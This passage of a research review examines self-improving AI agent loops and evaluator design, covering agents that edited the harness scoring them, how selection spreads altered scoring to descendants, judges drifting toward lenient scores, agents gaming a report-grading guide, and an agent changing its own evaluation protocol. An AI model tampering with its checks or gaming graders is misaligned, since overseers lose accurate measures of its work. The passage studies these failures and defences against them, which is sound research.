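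Some findings may therefore be plain bugs. They still matter, because a log that omits failures can mislead the next iteration even if the omission was accidental. But the audit doesn't show 166 attempts to cheat, as the everyday sense of "tampering" would suggest. It also doesn't show that the headline gains were false, since the improvements carried over to another benchmark and another language model. Sakana AI's "solely" is still too strong a conclusion to draw from reviewing the purposes of the edits, because an edit made for a good reason can damage the scoring.

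### How altered scoring passes to descendants

When an agent edits the harness that scores it, its descendants inherit the altered scoring because each child starts with its parent's code. They get the advantage without anyone deciding to cheat again. Faking the answer to one task affects only that result, so the next version would have to cheat again to get the same advantage. In HyperAgents, according to Mintlify, each new generation begins by applying all the accumulated edits from its parent's ancestry. NASA similarly used O-ring damage it had already accepted as the starting point for its next review, but reviewers there had to approve each launch.

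If the alteration raises the score used to choose parents, selection spreads it. The rule in *Hyperagents*, which resembles the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m)))

where a is the agent's score and m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. The rule then divides this by one plus the agent's number of working children. Suppose every honest agent scores 0.5 and one agent's altered code reports a perfect 1.0. Then m is about 0.67, and before the adjustment for children, the altered agent is about six times as likely as any one honest agent to become a parent. Once two of its descendants also report 1.0, m rises to 1.0, and each altered agent is about 75 times as likely as an honest one. Real progress within the altered branch also becomes invisible, because every member has the same perfect score.

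This example assumes that the agent can affect its official score, as it could in the marker experiment. HyperAgents' fixed evaluator is meant to prevent that, but an agent can still pass on its own faulty records, memory or evaluation code.

The audit supports the claim that such edits persist. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. These agents had an average of 3.5 and 5.2 findings, respectively, and Wang and colleagues describe a buildup over time.

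That buildup doesn't show that tampering helped those agents win. At the average rates for all iterations, three changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce about 3.5 findings, and five or six changes in HyperAgents would produce about 5.2. A line of descent with at least that many changes could accumulate that many findings even if tampering had no effect on selection, and false alarms would stay in the count like real faults. A better test would compare the rate of findings among the winners' ancestors with the rate in the rest of the archive.

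Inheritance makes the source of a fault easier to trace. With a complete archive, researchers can find the version that introduced an edit and restart from its parent. They would also have to retest every descendant under the original scoring, since the altered code may have produced the descendants' scores too. They still could not recover the work that might have come from agents that left their scoring alone if the altered branch had not replaced them as parents.

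## Planned replacement of the evaluator in the Red Queen Gödel Machine

HyperAgents kept its official evaluator out of the agents' reach to prevent gaming, but a fixed test eventually stops distinguishing good work from better work. Computer scientist Alex Iacob argues in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about his team's research, that such a test defines progress as well as measuring it, so an agent cannot improve beyond what the test can detect. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test, so a loop needs a judge, and the best judge available at the start may be poor.

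Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran into the first problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, when an agent wrote papers for an automated reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the scoring set, so better papers could not have scored higher. Yet the same reviewer was right about only 78 percent of human-written papers with known decisions.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators during the search, following a rule that the agents cannot edit. "Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

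### Models that judged themselves

An obvious way to let an evaluator improve is to use the same model for the work and the judging. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's language model Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of 5, using a fixed guide that gave points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They then trained it to write more answers like the one it rated highest and fewer like the one it rated lowest. The newly trained model wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

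The judge improved by the available measure, ordering pairs of answers as people had 78.7 percent of the time at first and 81.7 percent two rounds later. The answers also improved, according to both GPT-4 and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. But the average answer more than doubled in length, and automated judges tend to favor long answers. Yuan and colleagues left open how much of the improvement the added length explained, and whether the model could game its own grading.

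A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), contains clearer evidence of drift. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, also compared pairs of its own gradings and chose the better one, and the researchers trained it to grade more like its choices. When two gradings gave different scores, the model chose the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. As a result, the judge's average score for answers written by the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although neither the original model nor the grading guide had changed.

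The answers did improve by an outside measure. When GPT-4 compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model's win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. The training used only the judge's ranking of answers, which can be correct even when its scores are generous. But as scores bunched near the maximum, the judge became less able to tell answers apart, and its early gains in agreement with human rankings did not last. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

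Both teams measured how well their judges agreed with people, but neither made a new judge pass that test before it could grade the next batch, a requirement that the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds.

### Epochs, anchors and erasure

The system builds on HyperAgents, and Iacob's team put the evaluators in the same editable program as the other agents. In the paper-writing experiment, for example, the program contains a writer and a reviewer, and the rewriting agent can change either. The search then proceeds in epochs:

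1. The system freezes a copy of the current reviewer, which scores all the writers' papers for the whole epoch. New reviewers can appear in the archive during this time, but they don't score the writers.
2. The system tests the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of human-written papers. Conferences had accepted half of them and rejected the other half.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current reviewer with its challengers using only their anchor results. A challenger takes over only if its score is strictly higher.
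4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and begins a new epoch.

In the other experiments, the anchor for proofs is a set of human-graded Olympiad solutions, and the anchor for code is a set of patches (proposed changes) already labeled as acceptable or not.

Each record lists the evaluators that influenced it, so the system can erase only the affected scores and keep the results of automatic tests and anchor checks. It rescores an old agent only when the search returns to that agent, which saves computing time. The researchers can keep the old papers and logs for auditing, but these no longer guide the search.

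The checkpoints become less frequent over time. In the paper-writing run, which had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, they came at powers of two, so the last was at 8,192. Replacing an evaluator can mean reprocessing every record so far. This schedule keeps the total number of records reprocessed during the run below twice the budget, or 24,576. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the total could reach about 750,000.

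Because of the erasures, the system's own score is a poor guide to its progress. The score typically drops when a stricter evaluator takes over and then climbs again. In a set of smaller runs, the writer facing a fixed reviewer ended with an acceptance rate of 100 percent, compared with 90 percent for the writer facing replaceable reviewers. The higher rate doesn't show that the first writer was better, because the fixed reviewer was right about only 78 percent or so of the anchor papers, while the other system's final reviewer was right about roughly 95 percent. The 95 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the system chose that reviewer for its anchor results. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare systems on separate tests rather than on the scores that guided each search.

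It is less clear how much erasure itself helps. When the researchers turned it off, old scores outweighed new ones, so replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. However, the final reviewer's anchor accuracy was 93 percent without erasure and 95 percent with it, each with an uncertainty of about ten points.

The same mechanism can change a task on a schedule set in advance. In a robotics experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The researchers added an obstacle to some of the trials after 20 evaluations and a wider one after 50. In the obstacle trials, they also shifted part of the score from keeping the right speed to holding direction. They report that the resulting agents were better at designing rewards for a different skill, jumping.

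### How a challenger wins

A reviewer that gets 8 of 10 anchor papers right has the same accuracy as one that gets 80 of 100 right, but there is much less evidence that it is good. The system allows for this with what Iacob's team calls a best-belief score. If S is the number of successes and F the number of failures, the score is the 5 percent quantile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

This distribution shows how plausible each accuracy is given the results, assuming all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand. Its 5 percent quantile is a cautious estimate because the true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of being higher.

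| Anchor results | Share correct | Best-belief score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.530 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.636 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.725 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.762 |

A challenger with 8 or even 9 correct out of 10 therefore could not replace a reviewer with 80 out of 100. A challenger with 10 out of 10 could, and that may be too easy. If 20 challengers each have a true accuracy of 75 percent and the system tests each on ten papers, there is about a 69 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right and replaces a reviewer that is probably better. The score accounts for having little evidence about one candidate, but not for the greater chance of a lucky result when there are many. Further testing may expose the mistake by a later checkpoint, but the worse reviewer would guide the search until then.

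Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a replacement can be:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Here Q is an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and η is the largest difference between any candidate's best-belief score and its Q. The proof has three steps. First, the new evaluator's Q is at least its score minus η. Second, its score is higher than the old evaluator's score, because otherwise it would not have won. Third, the old evaluator's score is at least its own Q minus η.

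This guarantee is very weak when there is little data. If a reviewer has a true accuracy of 80 percent and gets 80 of 100 papers right, its best-belief score is 7.5 points too low. If that is the largest error, the bound allows accuracy to fall by 15 points. If the reviewer gets 8 of 10 right, the error is 27 points and the bound allows a fall of 54 points. The actual risk is usually much smaller, because the scores of candidates with similar amounts of data are too low by similar amounts.

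Unlike NASA's small steps, the errors need not add up over many replacements. The system tests every candidate against the same anchor and can reinstate an earlier evaluator if it scores best. In one run, the system replaced its code reviewer 11 times but used only 8 different reviewers, so it reinstated some of them. As long as the old evaluators remain in the comparison, each new one is within 2η of the best of them.

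The bound applies only to accuracy on the anchor. It doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will judge the loop's own products well, that the agents will improve, or that the anchor's labels are right. The proof also assumes that a frozen evaluator stays the same. These evaluators are instructions and code that call a commercial language model, so an update by the model's provider could change their verdicts during an epoch, which Iacob and colleagues list as a limitation. Such a change would be criteria drift in the strict sense, since nobody running the search would have decided on it.

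### Results against a fixed evaluator

The researchers compared their system with a similar search whose evaluator stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the Red Queen system's best coding agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent) and the baseline's best solved 21 (75.0 percent). With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 68.8 percent in a simple harness at the same setting. The Red Queen search had also used more tokens by the time it found its best agent, 587 million against the baseline's 429 million. On Polyglot, an easier coding benchmark, the Red Queen system solved 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline solved 116.

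DeepSWE has automatic tests, so the evolving code reviewer was an additional source of feedback, and it seems to have been a poor one for most of the search. Every reviewer except the last accepted at least 80 percent of the patches that failed the tests, and the system had replaced its reviewer only three times by the time it produced the winning agent. The final reviewer accepted 20.8 percent of failing patches, but only 35.0 percent of passing ones. The reviewers' verdicts can therefore explain little of the winner's advantage. The winning agent's ancestors contained changes to how it used reviews when revising its own code, and those may have helped more.

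The gains in paper writing were much larger. Each writing agent produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers decided which to accept.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-evaluator writer | Papers accepted, best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| HyperAgents' reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| The fixed-evaluator search's reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| The Red Queen system's reviewer | 10% | 31% |
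| Mean of all four | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Mean without the Red Queen reviewer | 25.7% | 43.7% |

The panel includes a reviewer from the same search as the winning writer, which could have favored that writer, but the gap is still 18 points without that reviewer. The winning writer took 222 million tokens to find, about five times as many as the baseline's writer. The larger search doesn't explain the result, though, because another Red Queen writer, found after 45 million tokens, averaged 38.8 percent.

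A more serious weakness is that all four reviewers run on the same language model, GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. The reviewers have different instructions but probably share many blind spots. No human expert read the papers. The experiment is good evidence that the writer got better at satisfying several automated reviewers, including some it had not trained against, but much weaker evidence that the papers were better science.

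The proof results are closer. Three automated graders gave marks out of 7 to each agent's solutions to 20 Olympiad problems. One competitor was IMO25, a system people designed for Olympiad problems.

| Proof writer | Mean score and standard error | Mean without the Red Queen grader | Proofs given full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen, best found | 4.33 ± 0.41 | 4.03 | 48.3% |
| IMO25 | 4.07 ± 0.42 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
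| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 3.60 | 45.0% |

The error ranges overlap, and they understate the uncertainty because their calculation assumes that three grades of the same proof are independent. The Red Queen agent's lead over IMO25 also disappears when the grader from its own search is excluded. The agent produced fewer perfect proofs than IMO25 but more that were nearly complete.

A separate experiment compared the graders' scores with human grades of 548 proofs. The full system's grader matched the human grade exactly 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for a version where graders could evolve but never replaced the one guiding the search. Each estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the experiment doesn't show that replacement produced a better grader. The University of Cambridge reports that the team regards the work as preliminary.

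### The reviewer that favored AI-written papers

An evaluator can do well on human work and still misjudge the work the loop produces. The most accurate reviewer in the study came from the fixed-evaluator search and correctly judged 88 of 100 held-out human papers. It accepted 45 percent of those papers but 64 to 86 percent of the AI-written ones, depending on the writer.

To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues changed how candidates were scored. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and candidates in the next epoch earned credit for rejecting them. Half of a candidate's score came from accepting the good human-written papers, a quarter from rejecting the bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI papers. A reviewer that rejects everything therefore scores no better than one that accepts everything.

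The search then settled on a reviewer with stricter instructions, including not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". It accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of those by the two Red Queen writers, but only 10 percent of those by the fixed-evaluator writer. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 percent, down from 84 percent for the earlier reviewer. The published rates imply that the earlier reviewer accepted about 38 of the 50 good human papers and 4 of the 50 bad ones, while the new one accepted about 31 and 1. Accuracy therefore fell because the new reviewer rejected about seven more good papers.

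Whether this is a correction depends on what the right acceptance rate for the AI papers was. The writer drafts each paper from the title and abstract of a real one, at first in a single call to a language model that runs no experiments, so even accepting AI papers at the same rate as real ones may be too generous. But if later writers produced sound research, the same rule would reward reviewers for rejecting it, because every AI paper that the old reviewer accepted counts as a mistake. The system has no human judgments of those papers to show when the rule is no longer appropriate.

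The change is still a good example of criteria revision. The researchers identified a bias, wrote down the new formula and applied it between epochs, so they never mixed scores from before and after. The formula also moves the target that reviewers have to meet, which weakens the earlier guarantee. Let δ be the largest change in any evaluator's Q when the system updates its collection of AI papers. The bound then becomes

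Q(new, after the update) ≥ Q(old, before the update) − 2η − δ

### If the anchor is wrong or outgrown

The agents can rewrite the writer, the reviewer, the rewriting agent's own instructions and most of the tools, but not the anchor's labels, the scoring code, the checkpoint schedule or the rule for replacing an evaluator. They also never see the results that decide which agents win. By Argyris's definition, even the search for better reviewers is single-loop learning, because the standard that reviewers must meet stays the same. In the paper experiment, people made the only deeper change, which was to penalize acceptance of AI papers.

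This method depends heavily on the accuracy of the anchor's labels. Suppose 10 of its 100 labels are wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 90, while a reviewer that had learned the labelers' mistakes would score 100 and replace it. More testing would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong choice. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that conference decisions and Olympiad grades are imperfect, and that a weak or biased anchor would let evaluators drift.

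A sound anchor can also become too easy. Once several reviewers get nearly everything right, the remaining differences are mostly luck. If they all achieve perfect scores after the same number of tests, they tie and the current reviewer stays. The evaluator is then fixed again, and the anchor imposes the kind of ceiling that the designers wanted to remove from the test. Iacob's team writes that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to the standard of quality it encodes. Going further requires an additional objective, such as the penalty for accepting AI papers, or new labels from people.

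The agents' work may also stop resembling the anchor long before the reviewers reach a perfect score. The DeepSWE anchor contains real patches from three recent models, and its failing patches pass 91 percent of their tests on average, so it is hard for reviewers today. A later agent might make subtler mistakes that no patch in the anchor contains. New examples labeled by people could fix this, but they would also change the standard for reviewers, so the system would have to retest the old reviewers on the new anchor to tell whether reviewing had improved.

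Without an anchor, the method seems to lose much of its benefit. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Red Queen method to tasks without labels, where evaluators had to rely on what they could observe. On a set of office workflow tasks, the adapted method succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for a search that changed only the working agent. On a banking benchmark, both succeeded 41.2 percent of the time. This was not a full trial of the Red Queen design, because Lin's team was testing a competing method and gave each search only three rounds per task. The competing method scored 37.0 percent on the office tasks and 49.5 percent on the banking benchmark. A search that used the benchmarks' real scores did best, at 42.6 and 56.4 percent.

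### Other loops with changing judges

Several other systems from 2026 also change how they judge, but they keep different things fixed. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Argyris for the idea that organizations improve how they work as well as what they produce. Its system has one population of programs that solve geometry problems, such as packing circles, and another of "optimizers", which are instructions for improving programs. Optimizers can also rewrite one another. To rate the optimizers, the system gives several of them the same programs to improve and compares the results. The optimizer whose program scores higher wins the match, and the system updates the ratings as in chess.

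These ratings are relative, so the same number can represent different ability at different times. But the function that scores the geometry solutions never changes, which makes it easy to tell whether the solutions are improving. Escher-Loop reached the highest peak score on all three problems tested. This design relies on already having a reliable test.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses labels much more sparingly than the Red Queen system does. Without any reference answers, it revises a grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and those of a solver, the agent that does the tasks, in even-numbered rounds. It uses a separate labeled set only to decide when to stop and which versions to keep. A worse grader can therefore replace a better one for a while, although the final selection should exclude it.

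On a benchmark of financial questions, DUET's solver scored 96.5 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for the better of two methods with a fixed, untrained grader. The benchmark's own evaluator produced these scores, so a lenient grader could not have inflated them. After training, the grader agreed with that evaluator about which of two answers was better 75.0 percent of the time, up from 67.9 percent. On two of the other three benchmarks, the grader improved by less than a percentage point.

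Alternating between the two agents appears to matter. When Gao and colleagues revised both in every round, the solver scored 95.4 percent and the grader's agreement was 70.1 percent. They argue that alternating helps because it is easier to tell which change had an effect when only one agent changes at a time. They also report similar results without using the labeled set to select versions, which suggests that a grader can sometimes improve without an anchor, at least over a short run. No human judged the results, and the method does not guarantee similar results over a much longer run.

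*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens without an anchor. Its system, Double Ratchet, builds its own metric by combining small programs that each detect one kind of fault. It trains the metric to agree with only ten trusted examples, then audits it on further examples not used in training. On coding, database queries and report writing, agents guided by this metric achieved 88 to 110 percent of the improvement they achieved with correct answers or the best available grading guide. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric stopped detecting anything useful.

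Even with those safeguards, the agents learned to game the grading guide for reports. The anchor kept the metric from collapsing but did not expose the gaming. An independent judge outside the loop, one the agents were not trying to satisfy, caught the problem, and adding or fixing a single detector repaired it. Another judge, which took account of the task, then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77 percent of the comparisons that had a winner.

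## AI agents as designers of evaluations and judges of research

The Red Queen system's evaluators stayed accurate because people had labeled the anchor. An AI system with full authority over its own standards would have no human labels to rely on, and would have to choose what to test, write the questions and grading rules, and notice when its evaluator measured the wrong thing. Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents can build a useful, low-cost copy of an existing test but are much weaker judges when there is no test to copy.

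### An evaluator in three hours

A research loop that modifies a language model must measure after every change whether the model got better. Running large benchmarks each time is slow and expensive, so people often build a smaller substitute. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to build one. Each agent was a language model in a coding harness made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

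Each agent had three hours, $100 to pay for its own work and another $100 to try out questions on other models. It had to submit at least 100 questions with working graders and fixed weights. The resulting evaluator gave every model one score for coding, one for reasoning and one for "co-work", which covers office tasks such as gathering information and preparing documents. Zhang and colleagues then froze the evaluator, ran it on 13 models with a spending cap of $120, and compared its scores with the models' published results on 14 established benchmarks. While designing the evaluator, an agent could test its questions on only four of the models and see results from only six of the benchmarks. The other nine models and eight benchmarks were held out to test the evaluator.

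This experiment measures how well agents can reproduce standards that people already accept, so it can't show whether the agents would choose better ones. In Argyris's terms, all nine agents were doing single-loop learning.

### Matching the order and matching the scores

Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the new evaluator ranks in the same order as the established benchmark. Suppose four models have these scores.

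| Model | Established benchmark | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 |

The four models form six pairs. The evaluator matches the benchmark in ranking A above the other three and C above D, which earns four points. It reverses B and C, for no points, and ties B and D, for half a point. Its pairwise agreement is 4.5/6, or 75 percent. An evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 50 percent.

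Zhang and colleagues also measured score agreement, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order:

100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x stands for the evaluator's scores and y for the benchmark's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A perfect match gives 100. If the new evaluator had scored the four models 50, 40, 30 and 20, the order and the gaps would be right, but every score would be 30 points too low. The variances and the covariance would all be 125, and score agreement would be 100 × 250/(250 + 900), or about 22. This error is a problem for a loop that uses a fixed pass mark, though not for one that only compares a new version with the old one.

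### Results against a random sample

Grok 4.7 designed the evaluator with the highest pairwise agreement, 74.9 percent. No evaluator could have reached 100 percent, because benchmarks for the same kind of work sometimes rank the same two models differently. The best possible ranking for each kind of work, chosen with all the results known, would reach 91.2 percent. Grok's evaluator got about 60 percent of the way from 50 percent, the score of an uninformative evaluator, to that maximum.

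For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a test without any AI research. They chose 16 public collections of tasks, decided how many to take from each, and randomly drew 120 tasks in total. Twelve of the 13 models completed this sample, and the table compares all the evaluators on those 12.

| Designer | Pairwise agreement | Score agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1% | 22.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | 17.7 |
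| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5% | 20.5 |
| Random sample of public tasks | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 17.1 |

Seven of the eight agent-built evaluators beat the random sample on score agreement, but only four beat it on ordering. Fable 5.1 was one of those four, with a lead of 0.2 points. The ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, is not included because its evaluator ran out of money. The random sample contains a good deal of human judgment about which collections are worth using. Still, it did this well without any results from the benchmarks it was compared with, whereas the agents could see some of those results and adjust.

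Each agent ran only once, so the table is poor evidence about which model is the best designer. A second attempt by the same model might have done much better or worse than the first.

Different evaluators did best on the visible and hidden benchmarks. Fable 5.1's evaluator had the highest score agreement on the visible benchmarks, at 23.4, but it got 20.9 on the hidden ones, where Grok's got 26.1. On ordering, Grok's led on the visible benchmarks and Kimi K3's led on the hidden ones. A loop that picked its evaluator by either measure on the visible benchmarks would have missed the one that did best on the hidden ones.

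This doesn't mean that the agents generally overfitted to the visible benchmarks. Seven of the eight evaluators ranked the models better on the hidden benchmarks than on the visible ones. The random sample, which had not been fitted to either group, did too, so the hidden benchmarks were probably easier to match.

### Faults that survived the agents' own testing

The agents found and fixed some mistakes. In a trial of GPT-6 Astra's questions, a model lost a point for leaving out an average that the grading guide required. Astra noticed that the question didn't include this requirement and added it. It also relaxed a grading guide that required a specific design for a move to cloud computing, although the question left the design open. EvalGen's users had also refined their criteria by looking at graded answers.

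Larger faults were not caught. Fable 5's evaluator had to produce 39 scores, three for each of 13 models, but it reached its spending cap after 20.

Astra's evaluator included eight spreadsheet tasks. In 46 of 96 attempts, the model reached its answer limit without giving a final answer. Removing these tasks would still have lowered pairwise agreement on co-work by 12.6 points. The tasks helped distinguish the models, but partly by measuring which ones could finish within the limit. Like the five-minute training runs in autoresearch, the answer limit was part of the criterion, and a higher limit might have produced a different ranking.

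Grok's evaluator had 20 co-work questions, but six of them carried 94 percent of the weight. Grok had searched for weights that reproduced the visible ranking of the few models it could test, and put most of the weight on questions that all of those models had answered correctly. As a result, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tied at 100 percent on co-work. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with equal weights within each kind of work, overall score agreement rose from 22.2 to 37.0, far above any evaluator in the table, and pairwise agreement barely changed.

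Some questions tested almost nothing. One question from DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for a count of letters and included the answer. DeepSeek's questions tended to be easy for a program to grade, and most models scored near the maximum on its coding and co-work questions.

But questions that are easy to grade can make an evaluator cheaper to run. Grok's evaluator also used short questions with automatic graders, and running it on the whole panel cost $8.63. Fable 5.1's evaluator had almost the same number of questions but cost $109.41, largely because its questions required long professional documents, which another model had to grade. A loop may run its evaluator thousands of times, so the cheaper one could be the better choice even if it were slightly less accurate.

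### Choosing between research proposals

Many research decisions have no established benchmark to copy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers would. It used human preferences as the standard because much of this research concerns the risks of future systems, so nobody can yet check which proposal would reduce those risks more.

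Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether a judgment was reliable, Baig and colleagues compared it with those of the other two researchers on the proposal, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

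The researchers whose judgments served as the human standard often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement reached 68 percent only when a researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In recordings of the discussions, about 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 17 percent came from someone misreading the proposal. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Better evidence would not necessarily settle this last group, because those disagreements were about the criterion itself.

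For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other 18, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing.

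Even a perfect judge would probably not score 100 percent. Suppose researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p and make mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. On these simple assumptions, a judge who always picked the better proposal would match the labels about 87 percent of the time.

Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on about 55 of the 92 pairs, which is only barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, there would be a roughly even chance that the highest-scoring model would match at least that many. Fable 5's agreement rose with more reasoning effort, from 48 to 60 percent, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored one proposal at a time. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although both tests used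 the same 92 pairs.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question used to generate them, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, agreement rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals came from the same question. Some models did better after seeing examples of the researchers' preferences, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A research loop that used such a judge would learn to produce proposals that match particular researchers' tastes.

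The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments while each model worked alone. But the researchers had only 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussions. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

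Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found similar results in a very different field, management research. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting research pitches into four levels of quality. Models that they trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Models may be able to learn some of this judgment from records of past decisions, but a model trained this way learns what journals have tended to publish, including their fashions.

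Larger tests would give more precise estimates of accuracy. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings of how sound each one was. The standard error for a model near 50 percent accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points with that many proposals, compared with about 5 for 92 pairs.

Models have done better when someone else had chosen the measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in August 2026 that AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measured. Current models seem to have more trouble deciding which work deserves a high score than finding ways to raise a score they have been given.

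### Writing the grading guide before the research

Open-ended research tasks often don't state the evaluation standard, so agents choose one themselves. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a research agent whose instructions left the evaluation protocol open, and which changed the protocol on some of its training runs. This is a small case of criteria drift, because nobody had decided to change the standard.

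*Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (August 2026) introduced AutoSciRub, which has the agent write a grading guide for its task before it starts the research. The guide is executable, so the agent can run its checks. The agent uses the guide to plan experiments, checks its results against each criterion, and revises the work where it falls short. The paper reports that this improves the agents' research, which is plausible because a written list of criteria makes it harder to forget an analysis or draw a conclusion without enough support.

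If the guide then stays fixed, it also works somewhat like a clinical trial registration, since the agent can't see its results and then choose a standard they meet. But fixing a standard in advance doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. An agent that misunderstands the task can write the misunderstanding into the guide and then meet the guide's standard perfectly. The work has improved only if it also does better by a standard the agent didn't write.

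Having people check every guide takes a lot of time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours correcting and testing guides that Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had drafted. Guides drafted by newer models may need less correction. Human checking also has limits, because experts may discover some of their criteria only after seeing the work, as the people who used EvalGen did.

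Another option is to have AI systems check one another. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) does this for rubrics used to grade financial research. One model drafts the rubric, and a model from a different family reviews every item under rules set by human experts. Ordinary code rejects any output that breaks those rules, and if the process fails, the program requests human intervention. Using different families should reduce shared blind spots, but two models can still agree on a bad criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) cites a finding that machine-written rubrics diverged from human-written ones, and a warning from the same research that agreement between judges is not the same as validity.

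*Infinity Machine* (2026) replaces human approval of the evaluator with automatic checks. By default, its agents look for open problems whose best known answer is a number or object that a program can verify exactly. An agent writes the problem statement, a verifier and at least four test cases with known outcomes, including invalid answers that the verifier must reject. After the search for solutions, a fresh agent receives only the problem statement and the best solution, writes its own checker and tests the solution again. This should catch many bugs in the original verifier, and solutions that exploit them. It protects much less against a mistake in the problem statement, because both checkers are based on that statement.

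## Research agents working under a score they cannot change

When agents write their own tests, someone still has to check that the tests measure the right thing. In several experiments from 2026, researchers chose the score themselves, computed it separately from the agents, and let the agents change nearly everything else.

### An agent that rewrote another agent

AIDE², a system built by Weco AI, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its fixed budget runs out, it submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewrite by running the new research agent on a set of tasks and averaging its private scores, which come from data the research agent never sees. It keeps the rewrite only if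 the grade is the highest so far.

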